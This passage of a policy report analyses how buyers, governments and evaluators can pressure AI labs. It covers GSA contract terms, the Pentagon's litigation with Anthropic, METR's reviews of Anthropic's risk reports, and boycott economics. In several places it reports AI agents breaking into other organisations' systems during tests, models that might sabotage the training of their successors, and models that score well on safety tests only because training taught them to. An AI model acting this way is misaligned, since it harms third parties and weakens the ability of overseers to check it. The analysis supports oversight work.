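| Government's own tests | Allowed at any time | Final clause kept them | Politics, reliability and possibly severe risk |

The sellers won most of what they wanted in under seven months. They had trade associations, a public comment process that GSA had to take seriously, and products that agencies already wanted. Private buyers have no comparable way to jointly object to a lab's standard terms.

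### How the final clause would catch a problem

The seven-day notice is the closest the clause comes to a safety assurance about the model itself. A lab that loosened its model's safeguards against hacking to please security firms might have to tell the government. But the notice can arrive after the change, and the clause does not require the lab to tell the public. A lab could also release a much more capable model with equally strong safeguards without having to notify the government, even if the new model would be far more dangerous when someone bypassed those safeguards.

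The 72-hour rule is less useful for severe risk. It requires suppliers to report material violations of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier that trained a commercial model on agency emails would presumably have to report doing so. The rule probably would not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the agents broke into another company's systems and the attack did not involve government data.

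The government may run its own automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, so it does not have to rely on suppliers' reports. This is a stronger right than customers get from the private contracts described earlier, and it would cover a biology test. The March draft, however, provided for tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", with its safeguards on. Such a test can show whether the safeguards stop ordinary requests, but not what the model could do for a criminal who had removed them.

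Officials could also use the same right against suppliers for political ends. The government can suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a problem. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still gave officials some room to coerce suppliers, though less than earlier drafts had.

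If a lab suspects that officials will use a "safety" test to punish it for its politics, it will resist giving them access, and other buyers will learn little from the result. A test designed and published by outside scientists would be harder to abuse.

### Europe, Britain and California

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are voluntary terms that public buyers developed with the European Commission's support. The 2025 edition has a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter version for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight, and meet agreed levels of accuracy and security. It also lets the buyer audit the supplier.

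These terms mostly concern reliability and the rights of people the system affects. As with OMB's "high-impact" label, the risk level depends on how the system is used. A city that buys software to rank housing applicants needs the full version, but it may need only the light version for a general chatbot that drafts letters, even if the chatbot runs on one of the world's most powerful models.

British guidance is less demanding. The government's 2020 guidelines on buying AI advise officials to check the quality of their data, assess the system's likely effects, and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. A later note, now called PPN 017, offers optional questions for bidders. Asking whether a bidder used AI to write its bid helps keep the competition fair, and asking whether it will use AI to do the work helps the buyer find out what it is getting.

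Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models for severe risks, but labs give it access voluntarily. In 2025 the government signed nonbinding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services and cooperation with the institute. It could have made testing a condition of the sales, but it kept the two formally separate.

California has set conditions on AI purchases since Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 2023. Under guidelines issued in 2024, bidders must disclose generative AI in what they sell, and the state agency buying it must assess the risk before signing a contract. In March 2026, Newsom told officials to recommend certifications in which suppliers would explain how they guard against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These conditions mainly concern reliability and harm to individuals.

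A California law requires large AI developers to report safety incidents and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law applies whether or not the state buys anything from them.

### Could severe-risk testing become a condition of purchase?

None of the American, European or British purchasing terms described here requires a lab to pass an outside test for severe risks or to publish a safety framework before it can sell. Some include incident reporting, but it mainly protects the buyer's information and systems.

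An agency could start with the footnote in Vought's December memorandum. Suppose it scores bids out of 100, with 60 points for performance, 30 for price and 10 for evidence that outsiders have tested the model for severe misuse. One lab scores 50, 26 and 9, for a total of 85. A competitor with a slightly better and cheaper product but little evidence of testing scores 53, 28 and 2, for a total of 83. The first lab wins, but it would have lost 81 to 76 without the safety points. The agency has not banned any lab, and labs that want the next contract can see what to improve.

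Procurement law limits the safety terms that governments can set. In the EU, the criteria for awarding a contract must relate to what the authority is buying, so it cannot give points for a supplier's general corporate policies. An authority could probably ask for tests of the model on offer, but it would have trouble rewarding a lab for careful handling of unreleased models, the kind involved when OpenAI's agents caused damage.

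A town council would find it even harder than a bank to judge the evidence. A national testing body could do it once for all public buyers and publish a short list of the models it had examined and how thoroughly. Officials would then only need to check the list. Where the law already requires a published framework, a buyer could refuse any lab that had not published one. This would place no extra burden on honest labs, but the buyer would learn little about whether the framework was any good.

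### What discounted government sales are worth

Governments are small customers for the leading labs, though they may be the largest buyers in the world. If the US government paid $20 a month for each of its roughly two million civilian employees, it would spend $480 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That share could grow quickly as agencies adopt AI agents. At $200 a month per employee, it would be 7%, more than the average share for Anthropic's five largest customers.

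The labs have also sold to the government at prices so low that it had almost no financial leverage. Under a GSA program called OneGov, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Losing a customer on such terms probably saves a lab money. The labs made these offers to win later sales and a reputation as trusted suppliers, so the government could threaten only those.

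Cheap offers also make agencies dependent on a product before its price rises. Wilkinson describes agencies struggling with their reliance on promotional prices as the first deals were about to end. OpenAI moved its federal customers to usage-based pricing in September 2026. Anthropic followed in October, offering 40% off its usual token prices with no minimum purchase, despite its ongoing legal fight with the Pentagon.

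At the 75% margin used earlier, Anthropic keeps 75 cents of each dollar that a full-price customer spends. An agency pays 60 cents for the same tokens, which leaves Anthropic 35 cents after the same 25 cents of costs. The agency's threat to leave therefore puts a little less than half as much profit at risk as a full-price customer's. However, an agency without a minimum commitment can leave at any time.

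OneGov is also a rare case of buyers bargaining together, since GSA negotiates for all the agencies at once. In the deals it has announced, GSA has emphasized price. If agencies used $500 million worth of Claude a year at full price, each percentage point of discount would be worth $5 million. GSA could have accepted 38% off instead of 40% and, leaving Anthropic no worse off, asked it to spend the extra $10 million on a safety test with published results.

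### Would other buyers follow?

A government's approval can be worth more to a lab than the government's own spending, because it can attract other customers. Companies that hold government contracts may prefer the same models as the agencies they serve, and a bank's security staff will find it easier to justify choosing a supplier that a ministry has already examined. State and local governments can also buy technology through GSA's catalog.

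GSA has set a safety standard through its purchasing before. A 1964 law required GSA to demand safety features in the cars the federal government bought, and GSA listed 17, including padded dashboards and dual brakes. The government bought only a tiny share of American cars, but manufacturers soon made many of the features standard for all buyers. Congress began regulating the safety of all new cars in 1966, and the first national standards drew on GSA's list. In the mid-1980s GSA also ordered about 5,000 Ford sedans with airbags, when very few cars had them.

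Carmakers had a good reason to give everybody the same car, because a separate production line for the government would have been expensive. Software companies can make a special version much more cheaply, and labs already sell separate government editions of their chatbots. A lab can meet a rule about data storage or political neutrality by changing the settings only for federal users.

Early signs suggest that private buyers will copy the parts of the GSA clause that protect the buyer. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that companies borrow the clause's combination of notice before a model changes, access to the replacement and the right to run their own tests. These terms would make a company's AI more reliable, so a company could want them purely out of self-interest.

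If a lab had to let outsiders test a model for severe risks before selling it to a government agency, the public could benefit even if no other buyer copied the term. The government and public editions usually contain the same underlying model, so the test results would apply to both.

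## What happened when the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions?

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to get limits on military use removed from AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits. The government then tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every company that does business with the military.

### The contract and the two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists this history as undisputed.

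Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to block a forbidden use, so it relied on the military's promise to follow the terms. Usually it is the buyer who asks a lab for assurances about safety.

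In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

A military raid added to the tension. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to Palantir, a military software contractor, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that it made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did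 not object to that use of Claude.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

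### The order to stop using Claude

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The State Department, the Treasury and several other agencies began removing Claude within days.

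Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Yet the next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In court, the government stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behavior into a future version. Anthropic cannot reach a Claude model once the military installs it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

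### What the designation does in law

The Pentagon relied on two laws meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

| | Section 3252 of US defense law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function, among other things |
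| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the company from contracts for national security systems | Exclude the product from its supply chain, including contractors' work on its systems |
| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Latest known result | Court set the designation aside | Court upheld the designation; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

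Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to write software for a Pentagon command system and also to answer questions from airlines. Either designation would stop the first use. Section 3252 does not cover the second, and the ruling on the 2018 law concerned the Pentagon's own information systems. Hegseth's announcement would have banned both uses. Lin called this broader ban a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on other companies to stop dealing with the target, and found that no law authorized it.

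In practice, the designation can reach further than the law requires, because a company that earns $1 billion a year from the Pentagon would probably rather change its chatbot than argue about which uses are allowed. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticized the appeals court's ruling for leaving contractors uncertain. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

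### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

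On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. But she rejected its claim that the president's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

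The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. He also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

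Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, and thought it did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its own limits. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.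 No decision was publicly known in early December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems, while civilian agencies could buy it.

### Refusing to buy and punishing a seller

When a customer leaves a lab, the lab loses only that customer's spending. If the Pentagon had simply ended its agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million over two years. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

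Hegseth's ban was also meant to deprive Anthropic of revenue from other customers. Private boycotters can only ask others to join them. Using the Defense Production Act would have gone further by forcing Anthropic to sell on terms it had rejected. Lin therefore treated the government's actions as an exercise of state power rather than a buyer's decision about a contract.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this distinction much less useful to suppliers. If the ruling stands, a company that refuses a contract term could lose its own Pentagon contract and be excluded from other companies' Pentagon work, even if it has done nothing deceptive.

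### The best case for each side

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but the public does not elect an AI lab's executives. A company that sells trucks to the army does not decide where soldiers may drive them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier makes operations uncertain when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

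A phrase such as "mass surveillance" is also vague, and an officer may have no time to ask a company what it means. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If every lab set different limits, officers would have to keep track of what each model was allowed to do.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill someone. A manufacturer that believes its product is unfit for a use has good reason not to sell it for that use, even if it is legal.

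He objected to surveillance partly because Congress wrote the law on it before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people. Errors also matter, since a system that searched the records of 340 million Americans and wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag 340,000 people.

The government can decide what the military may do while a company decides what it will sell, but these principles conflict when the military depends on one supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, but replacing Claude took time. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing it passed in early September, and on September 11 Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were still completing the move. The danger of depending on one supplier is a much stronger reason to approve a second in advance than to punish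 the first.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the damage, because it was asking the court for protection.

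Even so, the threatened punishment was far larger than the contract. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the lost profit at a 75% margin would be $2.25 billion in a single year, 15 times the $150 million in profit that the whole contract might have earned.

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second, instead of collapsing as feared. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures on March 26, and she gave little weight to later sales as evidence that those measures were harmless. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so the figures do show that Anthropic could grow quickly without the Pentagon.

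Public support also helped Anthropic, as Claude gained many users during the dispute. Replacing $100 million a year in revenue would take only about 417,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, but replacing $3 billion a year would take 12.5 million. Sympathetic consumers could therefore make up for losing the Pentagon as a customer, but probably not for losing all the other customers the Pentagon might scare away.

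Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. The government still wanted some of Anthropic's products. In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, the company's new model with advanced hacking abilities. Having a model that officials could not easily replace may have protected Anthropic more than public sympathy did.

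### What other labs accepted

Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed similar Pentagon agreements in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four labs agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included warfare and military intelligence. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The request alone does not show that OpenAI supplied one.

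| Lab | Position on military use in 2026 | How its limits had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Offered to drop most other restrictions |
| OpenAI | Allows all lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons | Removed its general ban on military use in 2024; strengthened its surveillance terms in March 2026 |
| Google | Reportedly allows any lawful government purpose | Dropped its pledge against weapons and some surveillance in 2025 |
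| xAI | Reportedly allows all lawful uses | No comparable earlier ban is known |

Axios reported xAI's terms in February. In April, The Information reported that Google's agreement for classified work stated that the company's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. But the agreement reportedly gave Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

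The main difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, is that OpenAI's original terms allowed any surveillance the law allowed, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that applied whatever the law said. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That may be true of enforcement, because OpenAI runs its own safety software to look for forbidden uses, while Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to see whether the military obeyed it. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab.

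### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Google had had a dispute with the Pentagon once before, over Project Maven. Under that project, which began in 2017, Google supplied AI that helped analysts find objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and soon pledged not to build AI for weapons.

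The Pentagon gave the work to other companies, including Palantir, and did not try to cut Google off from other customers. Maven grew into a much larger program. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Google's employees changed what the company did for a while, but the military still got the technology.

Israel tried to rule out such a withdrawal in advance. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the contract barred the companies from shutting off services in response to boycott pressure. In 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that the companies also could not restrict how the government used their products, even if that use broke their normal terms of service. Google has said that Israeli ministries must follow those terms of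 service.

In September 2025, Microsoft, which was not a Nimbus supplier, cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. If the reports about Nimbus are correct, Google and Amazon would have to break their contract to do the same. Campaigners who want a supplier to be able to cut off a customer therefore need to act before the supplier signs the contract.

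### How a buyer can remove a safeguard

The Pentagon met most of the conditions for effective customer pressure. Its demand was specific, it could check compliance by reading the contract, and it had other suppliers. The demand was also cheap to meet, since deleting two lines from a usage policy costs almost nothing, whereas a new safety test might cost a lab $10 million. But a lab that deletes those lines may lose the trust of its staff and users.

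A buyer who wants a restriction removed also has an easier task than one who wants to protect the public, because it needs only one capable lab to agree. A safeguard against a dangerous use protects the public only if every capable lab keeps it. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being sold for two uses it considered unsafe, and the public argument probably helped OpenAI's critics win better terms on surveillance. But the Pentagon could still buy advanced AI from labs with looser limits. Congress could forbid the uses themselves, and the ban would apply whichever lab's model the military bought.

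## Which AI risks can customers not reach?

Customers can refuse to buy a model, but some of the greatest dangers come from models that a lab is still training or testing, or uses only internally. Even the Pentagon could bargain only over the versions of Claude that Anthropic was willing to supply.

### Models that customers cannot buy

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release these models, which had been difficult to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to use future models only inside the labs, and some thought the labs should stop training new ones.

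Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model used inside a lab may write software for the next model and have access to the systems that train it. If the current model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it could sabotage that training. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that misalignment that Anthropic knew about, or that appears only in certain situations, was more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use of its models than through customers' use. At the time, no customer could use Anthropic's most capable model.

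Testing is risky too, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. Claude models also broke into other organizations' systems four times during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models ran without the safeguards that come with released models, which is normal for such tests. A buyer who checked only those safeguards would have learned little about this danger.

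But a contract can cover how a supplier works as well as what it sells. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. More than 200 clothing brands then signed a binding agreement to have independent engineers inspect their suppliers' factories and to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs.

The contract clause suggested earlier requires a lab to report internal incidents, but it requires testing only before a release, so a lab that kept its best model to itself would never have to arrange the test. A buyer could instead ask for an outside assessment every three months, or before a new model gets access to the lab's research systems. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls regular assessments much more promising for detecting misalignment than checking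 a single model when it goes on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach that covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Accepting inspections would be a fairly small burden for a lab, but limiting its internal use of AI might be a large one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Without that help, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace and would need 20 months to make the progress it now makes in 12. Both estimates are very uncertain, but in the earlier calculation, even a three-month delay was worthwhile only if Anthropic thought it had about an even chance of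 losing its five largest customers at once.

### Who can check a lab's claims?

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented it. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A customer who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic might not realize that the main reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable.

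The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither.

Anthropic did redact METR's next study, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

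Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what the public can miss. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference matters because Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy, since revised, treated a doubling of the pace of progress as a danger threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

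In both cases the withheld evidence was less reassuring than the published version, so buyers should be cautious about relying on a lab's public reports. Yet publishing everything could help criminals or speed up competitors. An outside evaluator could review the private evidence on behalf of many customers and tell them what it concluded.

Anthropic has moved some way toward this. In October it gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR is allowed to say when Anthropic has redacted something and whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material. Outside scrutiny had already helped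 in August, when Anthropic found one of the four break-ins while gathering records to share with METR. That break-in dated from January, and Anthropic's own search had missed it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away their access whenever it likes. Customers could do something about the last problem. If Anthropic's largest customers had contracts that let them leave when METR lost its access, Anthropic would risk losing their business by ending it.

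Money should not be an obstacle. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. At $300,000 a year each, their time would cost around $160,000, far less than the $10 million test whose cost Anthropic's largest customers could share. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, which customers could pay for instead.

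Even a well-funded, independent evaluator would have no reliable test for whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure this. A model may do well on the tests only because the lab's training taught it to. Customers should therefore ask an evaluator to explain what it saw and how sure it is, and be wary of a simple pass or fail.

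### When a lab takes back a promise

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A customer could reasonably have chosen Anthropic because of this commitment, which the company dropped on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's (2026) reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It also argued that if careful labs paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*).

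Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without similar safeguards. They also accept the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

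Anthropic has replaced the pledge with nonbinding safety goals and a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover internal models that it thinks pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Williams and Freund came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but they worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

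Others were harsher. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

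There is little sign that customers reacted. No business is publicly known to have left over the change, and Claude topped Apple's App Store four days later, though many who downloaded it had probably never heard of the pause commitment. Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled in the second quarter. The Pentagon dispute and new models could have hidden a small loss of customers, but the change plainly did little harm to the lab's business.

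The analysts TechTarget interviewed advised companies to rely on their own controls, much as Nadella did. A buyer who cares about a lab's safety policy could do better by writing it into the contract. The lab would have to give notice before weakening the policy, and the buyer could then leave without a penalty. The contract should also specify who decides whether a competitor's behavior excuses the change, because a lab in a hurry would judge that poorly.

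One part of the new policy could make customer pressure more effective. Anthropic says it will make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and can adopt it at a similar cost. Customers who persuaded OpenAI to adopt such a safeguard could ask Anthropic for the same, though Anthropic could withdraw this promise too.

### Where boycotters go

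Anthropic's worry about pausing alone applies to boycotts as well, since pressure on one lab can help a less careful one. An example with invented figures shows when this makes the public less safe. Suppose a boycott targets a lab with 50 million users, while a more careful lab and a more careless one have 10 million each. Each million users adds 2 units of expected harm at the target, 1 at the careful lab and 4 at the careless one. The total is

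50 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 150

Five million users then leave the target for good.

| Where the five million go | Total harm if the target changes nothing | Total harm if the target cuts its harm per user by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All to the careful lab | 145 | 127 |
| Half to each | 152.5 | 134.5 |
| All to the careless lab | 160 | 142 |

If the target changes nothing, the boycott makes things worse unless at least two-thirds of the boycotters choose the careful lab. But if the target becomes safer, its 45 million remaining users benefit, and an improvement of just over 11% would make up for all five million boycotters going to the careless lab.

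Campaigners who ask people to leave one lab should therefore also advise them on alternatives, as QuitGPT did when it warned its supporters against Grok. Asking every lab for the same precaution would also help, because customers would have less reason to move to a careless one.

The example fits everyday misuse, which grows with the number of users. It fits the worst risks less well, since a terrorist needs only one account and an internal model can be dangerous even if the lab has no customers. For these risks, a lab's revenue probably matters more than its number of users. If the five million boycotters each pay $20 a month, the lab they choose receives $1.2 billion a year, which it can spend on training more powerful models.

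Some customers may switch to an open-weight model. A law-abiding company that switches doesn't give criminals anything new, because they could already download the same model. But if many businesses switch, developers will have more reason to release stronger open-weight models. Developers cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded or monitor for misuse on those people's computers.

### Does customer pressure help or hinder new laws?

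A law that binds every lab avoids much of this problem, at least within the country that passes it. Customer pressure could make such laws easier to pass by establishing standards for lawmakers to copy. Williams and Freund write that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that the frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Labs, rather than customers, wrote those frameworks. But if large buyers got several labs to accept the same outside test, the labs would struggle to convince a legislature that the test was impractical.

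Lawmakers who copy a voluntary standard may copy its weaknesses too. California's law lets labs decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks, and it did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such laws has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

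Voluntary promises can also weaken demand for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. So getting every lab to accept the same term, which is the best way to stop customers from moving to a careless lab, may also do the most to persuade the public that no law is needed.

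Gyges makes a similar accusation about AI, arguing that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That kind of reassurance is harder to believe now that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

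Experience with AI so far fits the more hopeful view somewhat better, because several governments passed laws after labs adopted voluntary frameworks. Nobody knows whether they would have passed stronger laws without the frameworks. Customers can reduce the risk of false reassurance by asking a lab to support a law as well as change its own conduct. QuitGPT did something similar when it demanded that OpenAI's executives stop funding campaigns against politicians who want to regulate AI.

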